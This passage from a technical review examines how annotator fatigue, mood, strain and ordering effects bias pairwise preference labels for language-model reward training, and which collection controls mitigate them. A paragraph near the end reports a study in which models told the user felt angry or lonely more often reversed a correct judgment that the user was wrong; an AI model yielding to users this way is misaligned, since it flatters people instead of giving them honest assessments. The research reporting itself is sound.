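A steady fall in $a_t$ would suggest fatigue, and a rise would suggest learning. None of the surveys showed a steady fall, and some showed a rise. A well-known 1994 study by Mark Bradley and Andrew Daly found a significant decline over as many as 16 choices, but it used a single dataset. In other studies that Hess and colleagues review, sensitivity rose over the first six or nine choices and then fell.

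In a Danish survey of 1,725 non-commuters, people leaned so strongly toward the option on the left in their first choice that travel time had no statistically significant effect. This lean shrank quickly in later choices, so the position term $p$ can depend on practice. If the same happens with written answers, leaderboards that collect votes from one-time visitors could have larger position effects than projects whose annotators judge hundreds of pairs.

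The weight people gave to different features also changed, and in several samples they became more sensitive to cost as the survey went on. Hess and colleagues suggest that respondents may have been discovering their true preferences, but acknowledge that a growing focus on a few features could also reflect fatigue. The same two explanations apply to an annotator who pays increasing attention to length.

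Making sixteen choices between short lists of numbers is very different from reading chatbot answers for a day, and there is very little direct evidence on the second task. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation*, Du (2025) had professional annotators compare pairs of model answers. The paper reports that "quality" declined by 0.08 an hour with a simple binary choice, 0.06 with a five-point scale, and 0.03 with a new slider-based method.

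The paper doesn't define its measure of quality or give a margin of error for these rates, and only five people used each method. If quality means the share of correct choices, someone who started at 73% would fall to the 50% expected from guessing in about three hours, which would be a remarkably steep decline. Du was also comparing a new method with its competitors, so an independent replication would be valuable.

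### The parole judges and the order of cases

The most famous claim about tired decision-makers comes from a 2011 study of parole hearings, in which Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges. The share of favorable rulings fell from about 65% at the start of a session to nearly zero just before a meal break, and returned to about 65% after it. Danziger and his colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions wears judges down and makes them more likely to choose the easier option of leaving a prisoner where he is.

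Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that the cases did not come in random order. The board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. These prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with a lawyer. Putting them at the end would produce a decline even if the judges never got tired, though these two rates alone can't explain a fall to nearly zero. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the pattern remained when they accounted for legal representation.

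In 2016 Andreas Glöckner pointed out another problem. Favorable rulings took about seven minutes and refusals about five, so a judge who avoided starting a long case just before a break would hear mostly quick refusals at the end of the session. Glöckner's simulations showed that such planning could account for part of the decline in favorable rulings. Fatigue may still have affected the judges, but probably less than the size of the decline implies.

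Preference projects can create the same problem. If annotators can skip a pair and return to it later, difficult pairs will pile up at the end of the session. An annotator about to take a break may also leave a pair of long answers for someone else.

Suppose the better answer leads by 2 in the first hour and by 1 in the second. An annotator whose sensitivity stays constant will choose it 88% of the time in the first hour and 73% in the second. An annotator whose sensitivity halved while the pairs stayed equally difficult would produce the same figures, because the equation contains only the product of sensitivity and lead. Researchers can tell the two cases apart if each annotator sees the pairs in a separate random order and cannot rearrange them. Hess and colleagues included only surveys with random orders for this reason, and they doubt that most earlier studies of fatigue met this condition.

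### What a log of comparisons can reveal

#### Speed

Fast responses can come from practice, carelessness or easy pairs. Davidson (2025), in *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty*, asked 1,854 people to compare 15 pairs of invented social media posts and choose which one was more likely to break a rule against hate speech. They took about 31% longer when both posts contained the same slur, after adjustment for how many pairs they had already seen. An annotator whose session ends with easy pairs will therefore seem to speed up even if their effort never changes.

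The format of the answers also affects how long a comparison takes. In *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), people took 79 seconds per comparison when they read the answers and 136 seconds when they listened to them, but rated the two tasks about equally difficult.

Faster annotation does not necessarily produce worse labels. The Setswana students sped up most between the first and second batches, while their agreement remained high. Their agreement fell sharply only after their speed had leveled off. They spent about as long on tweets they agreed on as on tweets they disagreed on.

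Response time is most useful for identifying choices made too quickly for anyone to have judged the answers properly. At 250 words a minute, reading two 300-word answers takes about two and a half minutes. An annotator who chooses between them after ten seconds hasn't read them both, although a glance may be enough if one answer is obviously broken.

#### Runs of the same side

If the sides are random, an attentive annotator without a position effect should choose left and right about equally often, with runs of same-side choices averaging two in length. About three runs of five or more will occur by chance in every 100 comparisons.

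Run length is good at detecting an annotator who clicks left 20 times in a row, but poor at detecting the same 20 careless clicks scattered among 80 attentive choices, because the average run rises only from 2.00 to 2.08. It cannot detect an annotator who clicks randomly or one who always picks the longer answer.

#### Repeated pairs

Repeated pairs can reveal lapses, but far fewer are needed when one answer is clearly better. If the better answer leads by 1 logit, an attentive annotator picks the same answer both times in 60.7% of repeated pairs, and an annotator with 20% lapses does so in 56.8%. Detecting this difference 80% of the time takes about 2,600 repeated pairs from each condition. If the better answer leads by 3 logits, the rates are 91.0% and 76.2%, and about 95 repeated pairs from each condition are enough. These figures assume that both showings take place in the same condition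 and that the annotator doesn't remember the first one.

Close pairs are a poor choice for detecting fatigue because people often contradict themselves on them anyway, as some did in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*. Easy pairs are less useful for detecting guideline drift, since giving length slightly more or less weight rarely changes an obvious choice. Testing for drift requires showing the same people closely matched pairs that differ in length, months apart. A consistent move toward the longer answer would suggest drift, and holding both tests early in a session would make tiredness a less likely explanation.

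Testing whether annotators' standards have changed requires the original annotators, not new ones. Hata and colleagues sent 15,000 image descriptions and answers to new workers after six months, and the majority verdict matched the original 99.3% of the time. This shows that the verdicts were repeatable, but not that the original workers' standards had stayed the same.

#### Agreement by session minute

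An analyst can also plot agreement between annotators against the time since each session began. A fall would be consistent with lapses, lower sensitivity, or annotators drifting in different directions. If everyone drifts in the same direction, agreement can rise, making the data look more reliable even though they are more biased. For example, two annotators judging equally good answers of different lengths should agree 50% of the time, but if both add 1.0 to the log-odds of choosing the longer answer, they agree 61% of the time.

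Annotators who stop early can also distort a plot of accuracy over time. Suppose half the annotators choose the better answer 80% of the time and the other half 70%, and the less accurate half leave after an hour. The average rises from 75% to 80% even though nobody has improved. Comparing each annotator's later choices with their own earlier ones avoids this problem, but it doesn't show how those who left would have performed if they had stayed.

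## Mood, stress and exposure to disturbing material

Tiredness can make an annotator less careful, but mood and stress could also change what the annotator looks for in an answer. A mood that makes both answers seem worse by the same amount doesn't change which one the annotator prefers. Mood can alter a preference label only if it affects the annotator's judgments of the two answers differently. This could happen if the annotator associates the mood with one answer, or if the mood changes how much weight they give to a feature such as warmth.

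### Feelings as information

Psychologists often explain the effects of mood with the feelings-as-information theory, which holds that people use their feelings to judge how much they like something, and can mistake a mood they already had for a reaction to it. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They asked 61 students to describe a happy or sad event vividly, and interviewed another 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People reported higher life satisfaction on sunny days. When the interviewer mentioned the weather, bad moods no longer affected the ratings, apparently because people stopped treating them as evidence about their lives.

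Nine later direct and conceptual replications of the effect, with 118 to 401 people each, produced mostly nonsignificant results, and the significant effects were much smaller than those in earlier research. Mood might matter more for preference labels, because annotators have no long-held opinion of two answers they have just read. Some older experiments found that mood had more influence on ratings of ambiguous things, such as peanut butter that tasted neither clearly good nor bad. But these experiments also used ratings, so they don't show that mood changes a choice.

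*Mood and Comparative Judgment* (Qiu and Yeung, 2008) tested how mood affects choices between options seen one at a time. Participants spent about 20 minutes writing about a happy or unhappy event, then looked at photographs of mango desserts one by one. In a version with two desserts and 55 people, 69.0% of the happy participants chose the dessert they had seen first, compared with 38.5% of the unhappy ones. The happy group also rated the first dessert higher than the unhappy group did (4.93 against 3.77), while the two groups rated the second almost the same. Qiu and Yeung propose that people attribute their mood to the first option they evaluate, then largely discount that mood when they evaluate the next.

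When people waited to judge until they had seen every option, mood affected their judgment of the last option instead. Annotators may also read both answers before judging either, so it's hard to predict which one a cheerful annotator would favor. In both cases, mood produces a position effect. The dessert results correspond to a lean toward the first option of 0.80 in log-odds for happy people and −0.47 for unhappy people. With so few participants, the true gap between the groups could be from about 0.2 to 2.4.

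If responses are randomly assigned to sides, side biases of this size would make a small true lead look about 14% smaller among happy annotators and 5% smaller among unhappy ones.

### Changes in what annotators reward

Randomizing sides doesn't help if mood changes the extra weight $b(s)$ on a feature. Some evidence of such changes comes from a set of consumer choice experiments that used films or music to alter people's moods. Participants in a good mood paid more attention to a product's extrinsic attributes (typically things like brand and price), and those in a bad mood paid more attention to intrinsic ones.

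It is difficult to predict how mood will change an annotator's preferences. *Reconciling Mood Psychological Distance* describes experiments on choices between luxuries and necessities. Its hypothesis is that people choose what matches their mood when the choice feels distant or hypothetical, and what might improve their mood when the choice feels close. A sad annotator who feels detached from the person asking for help might therefore find a warm answer less appealing than usual, while one who identifies with that person might find it more appealing.

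Mood may also affect sensitivity differently by topic. Asia Research News' *Lingnan University joint study*, a press release about a meta-analysis, says that people in a depressive mood are generally more accurate on complex questions that need deep analysis, but less accurate when they have to understand other people. If this applied to annotation, low mood could improve labels on technical questions and worsen them on requests for emotional support.

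### The state-shift hypothesis

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that sustained strain makes annotators favor emotionally validating answers. They separate three stages:

- A *state shift* is a systematic, sustained change in an annotator's condition during the work, shaped by working conditions and wider pressures.
- A *state confound* occurs when the recorded label reflects that condition instead of a stable judgment of the answers.
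- *Correlated state bias* occurs when many annotators share the same confound and the reward model learns it.

An annotator can be distressed and still judge answers as before, in which case their mood has shifted but does not confound their judgments. If distress pushed some annotators toward warm answers and others away from them, it would confound their individual judgments but cause little overall bias, because the opposing effects would largely cancel out.

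Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk expect strained annotators to reward responses with "survival level emotional authenticity". Such responses acknowledge the user's feelings immediately, validate them without conditions, mirror them, and stay with them for a long time before turning to advice or outside help. The hypothesis is based partly on attachment theory, in which distress makes people seek closeness and safety. However, annotators judge replies to other people, so the hypothesis also assumes that people who want comfort will prefer comforting replies even when these are addressed to someone else. Attachment theory alone does not establish this.

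Strain from disturbing material could affect preference labels in two ways. Annotators might label violent or abusive material for a safety project and still be strained when they later move to preference work at the same vendor. Or the preference task itself might include prompts about self-harm, abuse or other crises.

These routes should affect the data differently. Strain from safety work should appear as a delayed effect of earlier assignments, so detecting it requires each annotator's work history. If the distressing prompts are in the preference task itself, labels should change within a session as the recent share of such prompts rises. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say their hypothesis would be weaker if labels stayed stable after an analyst accounted for prompt topic, model version and guideline changes.

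### How far shifted labels move the average

The earlier rule that a fraction $f$ of shifted labels moves the average by $f\delta$ comes from mixing two probabilities. An annotator chooses the more validating of two answers with probability $p_0$ in the ordinary state and $p_0 + \delta$ in the shifted state, so the pooled probability is

$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

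With $f = 0.2$ and $\delta = 0.15$, annotators choose the validating answer over an equally good one 53% of the time instead of 50%. The formula does not include the number of labels, so collecting more does not reduce the shift.

The shift $\delta$ can vary between prompts and should be near zero for most factual questions. If 5% of the prompts involve distress, a three-point shift on those prompts moves the average for the whole dataset by 0.15 points. A developer who looked only at overall results would probably miss the shift.

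### Shared conditions and the design effect

Survey statisticians use the design effect to measure how much information is lost when annotators in the same group give similar labels. For groups of $n$ annotators who give one label each, with a correlation of $\rho$ between labels in the same group, it is

$$D = 1 + (n-1)\rho$$

Each label is correlated with $n-1$ others, which multiplies the variance of the average by $D$, so $N$ labels provide as much information as $N/D$ independent ones. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, $D$ is $1 + 199 \times 0.1 = 20.9$, which gives the earlier figure of 48 independent labels from 1,000 annotators.

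The table uses the three-point shift from above. The first three rows follow examples by Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, and the last row splits the same annotators into smaller groups.

| How 1,000 annotators are grouped | Correlation within groups | Equivalent independent labels | Margin of error (95%) | Expected shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five groups of 200 | 0 | 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 3 points |
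| Five groups of 200 | 0.1 | 48 | ±14.2 points | 3 points |
| Five groups of 200 | 0.2 | 25 | ±19.8 points | 3 points |
| Fifty groups of 20 | 0.1 | 345 | ±5.3 points | 3 points |

The expected shift is three points in every row, but correlation makes the average in any single dataset much less certain. For example, suppose each of five groups has a 20% chance of being under strain, and strain affects everyone in the group. There is a 33% chance that no group is strained and the labels do not shift, a 41% chance that one group is strained and the average moves by three points, and a 26% chance that two or more are strained and it moves by six or more.

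Hiring more people at the same five vendors would hardly help. As the groups grow, the number of equivalent independent labels approaches the number of groups divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.1, five groups are worth at most 50 independent labels, however many annotators they include.

All these inputs are illustrative, and some are hard to reconcile. If strain is the only thing annotators in a group share, a 15-point shift affecting 20% of labels can produce a correlation of at most about 0.014, even when each group is either entirely strained or not strained at all. At that correlation, the 1,000 labels would be equivalent to about 260 independent ones. Strain would have to shift preferences by about 39 points to produce a correlation of 0.1 by itself. A correlation of 0.1 is still possible, but most of it would have to come from other things the group shares, such as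 training or culture.

### What the evidence covers

There is good evidence that related kinds of annotation work are stressful. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research and press reports in which content moderators and safety labelers described repeated exposure to violent material, high daily volumes, little mental health support and pressure to keep working while distressed. One of the reports, published by *Time* in 2023, was about Kenyan workers who earned less than $2 an hour helping to make ChatGPT less toxic.

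Nobody has shown that such strain changes preference labels. There is little public information on how many safety labelers also do preference work, how vendors assign tasks, or what each person saw earlier. In the driving experiment described in the section on carry-over, videos shown earlier did change people's pairwise choices, but they were meant to change people's beliefs about the car, not to distress them.

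### Five predictions

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make five predictions (P1 to P5) and compare them with a simpler account in which training makes a model warmer by the same amount on every kind of prompt.

| Prediction | Expected result | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| P1: exposure | The longer annotators have been exposed to distressing content, the more they prefer unconditional validation | Proprietary records of individual annotators |
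| P2: prompt type | The validating pattern is strongest on prompts about trauma and loneliness, and weakest on neutral ones | Public model outputs |
| P3: differences between models | Models trained with different annotators and working conditions differ most on trauma-related prompts | Model outputs, plus information about annotators and their conditions |
| P4: validation and redirection | On distress prompts, affected models validate feelings more, relative to how often they redirect the user | As for P3 |
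| P5: refusals | On borderline prompts, such as those mentioning suicidal thoughts, affected models offer more support and fewer formulaic refusals | As for P3 |

P4 scores a response as $(V+1)/(R+1)$, where $V$ is the number of statements that validate the user's feelings and $R$ is the number that redirect the user to advice or outside help. A response with four validating statements and one redirection scores 2.5, and a response with two of each scores 1.

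Only P1 is about the annotators' own choices. The other four concern finished models, whose behavior has many causes. An analyst with access to annotation logs could test P1 by modeling the log-odds of choosing the left answer as

$$\eta_t = d_t + p_i + \beta E_t\,(v_L - v_R)$$

The lead $d_t$ and the position effect $p_i$ are the same as in the test for carry-over. $E_t$ is the annotator's exposure to distressing material so far, and $v$ measures how validating each answer is. A positive $\beta$ would mean that validation becomes more attractive as exposure grows. But vendors may give the most distressing work to particular people, and experience usually grows with exposure. Comparing each annotator with their own earlier choices solves only the first problem.

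An experiment could separate the effects of exposure from those of experience by randomly assigning annotators to distressing or neutral material before they all judge the same pairs. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in how often annotators choose the validating answer would take about 400 independent comparisons in each condition, and detecting a rise to 53% would take about 4,350. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest controlled studies with induced stress and comparisons of annotators with and without clinical training in regulating emotions. They note that such studies need ethical review because they could retraumatize participants.

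Their smaller planned pilot would collect five responses to each of 200 prompts from each of three training stages of Tülu 3, a public model, or 3,000 in total. It would test whether their measures can reliably detect the validating pattern, but not whether annotators' moods caused it, partly because GPT-4o provided the preference ratings for that model.

### Simulated moods

*It's Up to Interpretation*, a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, used language models to simulate annotators in different affective states. The simulated states led to different preferences. Pooling the labels hid these differences, and standard measures of agreement between annotators could not distinguish them from random noise.

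Suppose half the annotators are in a state in which they choose the warmer answer 80% of the time, and the other half are in a state in which they choose it 20% of the time. Two annotators picked at random will agree 50% of the time, as if everyone were tossing a coin. But two in the same state will agree 68% of the time, and two in different states only 32%. Researchers can detect this difference only if they have recorded the annotators' states.

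Low agreement can also reflect lasting differences between people. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared texts by leading models and agreed barely more than half the time, with an alpha of 0.070. Each annotator also rated the texts on separate dimensions, and the paper concludes that people weighed the dimensions differently rather than choosing at random. Repeating those ratings with the same people in different moods could show whether mood changes their weights.

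A researcher who controls the simulated mood can check whether an analysis detects its effect, and how much of that effect remains after pooling. But simulations can't show how large the effect is in people, or even which way it goes, because a model told to act lonely may reproduce common ideas about how lonely people behave.

Several language models could show the same effect of a simulated mood and all be wrong about people. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), eight models judged whether an argument would change someone's beliefs, and they agreed with one another substantially more than with people. Kappas between pairs of models ranged from 0.190 to 0.548.

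In other simulations, researchers assume the effect. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) simulated annotators whose moods varied over the day and whose fatigue reduced their performance by 2% or 4%. Choosing annotators by mood and fatigue as well as past accuracy reduced labeling errors. Knowing annotators' mood and fatigue would therefore be useful if these affect people as they do in the simulation, but the study did not test whether they do.

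### Other explanations for validating models

Strained annotators are only one possible reason that a model responds to distress with a lot of validation. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list several others. A company may have designed the model to be emotionally engaging, or added instructions after training that change its tone. Features such as voice can make a model seem warmer, and users may attribute feelings to it whatever it does. More than one of these explanations can be true of the same model.

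Models also react to information about the user's mood. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) added instructions saying that the user had been feeling, for example, angry, lonely or joyful. The models then became more likely to reverse a judgment that the user was in the wrong, and negative moods had a slightly larger effect than positive ones. With negative moods, however, models that had partly agreed with the user often moved to a neutral position, and they generally became less likely to move to full agreement.

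These results offer another explanation for unusually gentle answers to distressed users, but they do not show where the models learned to react this way. Preference training could be the source even if every annotator was calm, since most people would probably want a reply to a grieving person to be more comforting than a reply to a question about tax. That preference alone would produce the pattern in P2. To separate it from an effect of annotators' state, researchers would need to know whether the same annotators preferred less validation when they were not under strain.

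## How collection protocols and calibration control these effects

A project can prevent some of these effects, spread others evenly over the answers so that they act as noise, and measure the rest so that an analyst can adjust for them. The table lists the common controls in roughly the order a project uses them. The letters come from the general equation, where $a$ is sensitivity, $b$ is extra weight on a feature, $p$ is position, $c$ is carry-over and $\lambda$ is the lapse rate.

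| Control | What it removes | What it turns into noise | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sides | Nothing from a single label | $p$ | Slightly smaller measured leads |
| Both orders, shown to different people | The part of $p$ that annotators share | Individual leans | Two labels for each pair |
| Separate random order for each annotator | Nothing from a single label | $c$, and changes in $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$ during a session | More reading, because related prompts are far apart |
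| Williams design | $c$ from the preceding condition, if the analysis includes it | Longer-lasting carry-over | Practical for only a few conditions |
| Interleaving models and prompt types | Differences in drift between models | Drift within each model's comparisons | More switching between topics |
| Guideline training | Misreadings that affect $b$ | Nothing | Paid time, and perhaps genuine disagreement |
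| Warm-up items | Part of $p$ and $c$ early in a session | Nothing | The discarded labels |
| Session limits and breaks | Some of the effect of fatigue on $a$ and $\lambda$ | Nothing | Time |
| Tie and "cannot judge" options | Forced guesses, which are part of $\lambda$ | Nothing | Fewer decisive labels |
| Anchor items | Nothing, but they reveal changes in $a$, $b$ and $\lambda$ | Nothing | Labels that add little new information about the models |

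### Assigning sides

Recent protocols commonly randomize which item appears on which side. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), for example, 16 annotators compared pairs of research reports, and the one shown as "Report 1" was chosen at random for each pair.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a check in which three people compared the same 150 pairs, with a random order for each pair. Suppose all three saw the same order, the two answers were equally good, and each person leaned toward the first by 0.4 in log-odds. Each person would then choose the first answer 59.9% of the time, but the majority would choose it 64.6% of the time. Majority voting strengthens a bias that all the voters share, so the order should be randomized for each person as well as for each pair.

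*From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports randomizing the order for half of the assignments. If this means that the answers were swapped half the time, each model appeared equally often in each position. If it instead means that the other half kept a fixed order, one model came first in about 75% of assignments, and a lean of 0.4 toward the first answer would raise that model's win rate against an equal rival from 50% to 55%.

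Showing each pair to two people in opposite orders puts each answer once in each position. A position bias that both people share then favors neither answer. But opposite biases can still favor the same answer, as when answer A is on the left for someone who favors the left and on the right for someone who favors the right. Assigning annotators at random turns this effect into noise.

A second label on the same pair also uses money that could pay for labeling a new pair. Gooding and colleagues note that a well-known 2020 summarization project collected about one label per comparison to cover more material, although taking the majority of three would have raised agreement from 72% to 77%.

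### Ordering the comparisons

Carry-over averages out only if each annotator sees the pairs in a separate random order. Separate orders also keep any one pair from always appearing late in the session. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, make the same point about language models that judge a batch of items in sequence.

Order can also affect the results after collection. The Elo rating system updates scores after every comparison, so the final scores depend on the order in which the analyst processes the labels. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all the labels at once avoids this, but it does not remove carry-over from the labels themselves. In simulations by Haak and Schaer (*Pairwise Comparison for Bias Identification and Quantification*, 2025), Bradley-Terry scores matched the true ranking better than Elo scores in every setup.

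#### Williams designs

A Williams design is a set of sequences in which each condition appears equally often in each position and directly follows every other condition equally often. The conditions could be four types of prompt: factual questions (A), coding (B), creative writing (C) and emotional support (D).

| Annotator | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
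| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

Each letter appears once in every column, and each of the 12 possible ordered pairs of neighbors, such as A then B, appears exactly once.

The balance is imperfect because no condition follows itself. Suppose emotional-support prompts make annotators favor warm answers in the next comparison. This bias affects factual, coding and creative prompts once each, but never emotional-support prompts. The analyst therefore still has to include a carry-over term, which the design makes it possible to estimate.

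A design with an even number of conditions needs as many sequences as conditions, while an odd number usually requires twice as many. *Ptolemy* (2026) compared three data-analysis interfaces in six orders and assigned two of its 12 participants to each order. *edibble* (2023), which documents software for planning experiments, describes a study in which assessors rated Japanese compositions in orders taken from three ten-by-ten Williams squares.

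The design does not scale to thousands of unique pairs. Balancing 2,000 pairs would take 2,000 sequences, each containing all 2,000 pairs, or four million judgments. In most preference projects, each pair gets only one or a few labels, so it follows only one or a few other pairs. Projects can still balance the order of a few prompt types or models and choose individual pairs at random within them.

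Even where a Williams design is practical, the gain may be small. Li and Ding simulated the choice of the best of six items, using statistical models fitted to the yes-or-no ratings of two language models. For a judge that treated the first item in a batch very differently, the design raised the chance of picking the best item by 1.2 to 3.1 percentage points over random shuffling. It gave no gain for a judge with little difference between positions, and no clear gain when the analysis accounted for order. The advantage shrinks as the number of items grows, because the unusual first position makes up a smaller share of the sequence.

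#### Interleaving

Projects often evaluate each new model when it becomes available, so all of its comparisons come from a particular week. Suppose two equally good models are compared with the same baseline, and both write longer answers than the baseline does. If annotators' weight on length rises by 0.4 between the two evaluations, the first model wins 50% of its comparisons and the second wins 60%. If the two models' comparisons are instead mixed throughout the period, both win about 55%. This makes the comparison between the models fair, though both scores still include some drift.

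Interleaving distressing prompts with ordinary ones is harder to justify, because it spreads any carry-over across the whole session and exposes every annotator to the distressing material. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, by contrast describes sending all controversial, toxic or adversarial prompts to annotators with additional training in ethical annotation and safety. This protects the other annotators, but a difference between safety labels and ordinary labels could then come from either the annotators or the prompts. Giving both groups a small shared set of neutral pairs would help an analyst separate the two.

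### Training annotators

Guideline training can raise sensitivity by showing annotators what to look for, and it can correct annotators who give a feature too much weight because they misread the instructions. In the PLLuM project, every annotator completed a calibration phase with individual reports and group debriefings before production work. The project on research reports used 20 practice pairs with "gold" labels that its authors had agreed on after long discussion.

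Twenty gold-labeled pairs can expose a serious misunderstanding but cannot measure smaller differences between annotators, because an annotator who would agree with the gold labels 75% of the time in the long run will usually match between 11 and 19 of them.

#### Trials of training and question wording

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran the most direct experiments on training, in which they tried to move people's choices toward a particular statistical model of preference. Participants compared paths of a simulated delivery vehicle that gained or lost points as it moved. One model assumes that people prefer the path with more points, and another that they prefer the path with better decisions. For example, winning the lottery is a better outcome than losing, but buying the ticket may have been a bad decision either way.

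The researchers first showed 39 people the number that one model uses and 43 people the number that the other uses. Each group's choices fitted the corresponding model better than the choices of 42 people who saw no numbers (p < 0.01). The researchers then taught other participants, in groups of ten, to calculate one of the numbers and had them practice using it. This training also made choices fit the corresponding model better, for both models (p < 0.01). The tests appear to treat each label as a separate observation, although each person supplied 50, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

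Training did not always carry over to a new task. When participants learned a rule in the delivery game and then judged paths in a space game, only those trained to count points showed a significant shift. Those trained to judge decisions reported more difficulty concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that the training tired them. This group also had less room to shift, because people tended to judge decisions even without training.

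Changing only the question had a smaller effect. With nine people in each group, asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices toward the points model (p < 0.05), but asking which reflected "better decision-making" did not shift them significantly. In a version of the game with random events, a question intended to favor a third model significantly moved people toward the decision model instead. Developers should therefore test the effect of any new wording.

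Labels that fit the assumed model better do not always produce a better reward function. After people learned to count points, their labels fit the points model more closely, but reward functions learned from those labels performed worse than those learned from untrained people's labels. The researchers attribute this to a technical limit on what the points model can recover.

#### Changes to the interface

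Gooding and colleagues tested a new interface with six trained annotators who had used the old one for six months. Average agreement between annotators fell from a kappa of 0.59 to 0.46, then reached 0.52 over the last 100 items as they grew used to the new interface. The task had also changed, from picking the best of five summaries to ranking as many of the best as annotators wished, so the trial cannot show how much of the fall came from the interface. Because of this risk, a project should avoid changing the interface or the task halfway through. If a change is unavoidable, annotators should judge some of the earlier pairs again afterward.

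### Controls during the session

#### Warm-up items

Warm-up items let annotators get used to the task before their labels count. They may also reduce position effects, since people in the Danish travel survey favored the left-hand option most strongly on their first choice.

Warm-up pairs should cover the range of quality in the main task. *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing* (Draws, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of workers looking for paella pans in a list of products. If the first few products have nothing to do with cooking, an ordinary saucepan may seem more relevant than it would among real paella pans.

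#### Session limits and breaks

*Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows* reports an experiment on Amazon Mechanical Turk in which short breaks significantly improved worker retention when batches of tasks lasted hours. However, workers who stay do not necessarily remain accurate. If breaks keep tired workers who would otherwise have left, average accuracy late in the session could fall even though the breaks help each worker.

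Fixed breaks, such as one after every 25 comparisons, are easier to analyze than breaks that annotators choose, because someone who stops whenever a difficult pair appears will make the comparisons before a break look unusually easy. A session limit cannot control tiredness that annotators bring from other work. Draws and colleagues recommend stating a task's length at the start, because people who find it longer than expected may lose interest and do worse later.

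#### Ties and "cannot judge"

A tie option lets annotators mark answers that seem equally good, and a "cannot judge" option lets them mark answers they lack the knowledge to compare. With neither option, they have to guess in both cases. The project on research reports forced a choice, while *From Feelings to Metrics* offered ties and also asked for a confidence level.

When annotators can answer "tie" or "can't tell", the analyst must decide how to count those answers. Suppose annotators see no difference in 20 of 100 comparisons, and model A wins 75% of the other 80. Dropping the ties gives A a win rate of 75%. Counting each tie as half a win gives 70%, and forcing annotators to guess gives about the same. Both figures are correct, but the 75% applies only to pairs on which annotators had a preference. Excluding "can't tell" answers, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did, limits the result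 in the same way.

Annotators differ in how much evidence they need before they choose a winner, and tiredness could make someone declare more ties. Dropping ties may therefore remove more comparisons from late in a session than from early on, so ties should stay in the log.

#### Anchor items and quality checks

Anchor items are fixed pairs that are repeated throughout a session or project. The term is unrelated to anchoring, the tendency to judge things by an early reference point. Because the pairs stay the same, they cannot be the reason an annotator's answers to them change. As with other repeated pairs, easy anchors are best for detecting lapses and close ones for detecting drift.

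Many projects use checks only to exclude data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, removed 151 of 972 judgments (15.5%) because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behavior. Exclusion lowers the overall lapse rate, but anchors spaced through the session can also show whether lapses became more common later on, which exclusion alone does not.

### What published descriptions leave out

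*PANEL* (Spanio, Poltronieri and Rocamora, 2026) describes open-source software for human evaluation. The software supports attention checks and flags sessions in which a participant finishes implausibly fast or gives everything the same rating. It also keeps an event log and reports median response times. When people rate one item at a time, researchers can choose balanced random, blocked or counterbalanced orders. For pairwise comparisons, the software shows two outputs side by side, but the paper does not specify how it assigns the sides. The paper also does not mention rest breaks or repeated items, although researchers can add their own assignment methods.

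*Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what large developers disclose, found no information in Google's Gemini reports about how the company trained or screened its labelers, beyond general statements about good practice. Draws and colleagues reviewed crowdsourcing studies published at a leading conference between 2018 and 2020. They found that cognitive biases were relevant to most of the studies, but researchers rarely measured, controlled or reported these biases.

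A project that doesn't report a control may still have used it, but nobody outside the project can tell whether, for example, a model's high score came from a period when annotators were tired.

### When calibration imposes a standard

Calibration corrects an annotator's standard when the annotator has misunderstood the task or missed something others can verify, such as an invented citation. But if informed people could reasonably disagree on a question, such as how warm a reply should be, using calibration to settle it imposes a standard on annotators.

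The practice round in the project on research reports is meant to align how annotators interpret the criteria without enforcing a single preference. The project sets no fixed weights for the criteria because its authors want to learn how people trade them off. But the gold labels already reflect the authors' own weights, so an annotator who learns to match the labels may also learn the authors' taste.

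*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset collected from 3,603 people in five countries. Annotators could ask questions about how the task worked during the training phase, but they were instructed to rely only on their own opinions. That instruction suits a project meant to record disagreement, but it would be a poor choice for one in which everyone must apply the same safety policy.

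Higher agreement does not show whether training corrected annotators' mistakes or imposed a view on them. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) asked 77 crowdworkers to rate chatbot replies with any number they liked. Some first saw a reference reply with a value of 100. Their ratings were closer to 100 and generally more consistent than those of people who saw no reference, so part of the added consistency may have come from the number. In the 2020 summary project, agreement was about 65% to 80% when researchers worked separately and reached 95% when annotators discussed the comparisons. Discussion can reveal overlooked errors, but it can also lead people to defer to a confident colleague.

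A developer could check whether training corrects annotators' mistakes or changes their tastes by testing them before and after training on two sets of new pairs. One set would have answers that experts can verify, and the other would depend on taste. If agreement rises only on the first set, training has probably corrected mistakes. If it rises on both, the developer should compare the annotators' new preferences with those of untrained users.

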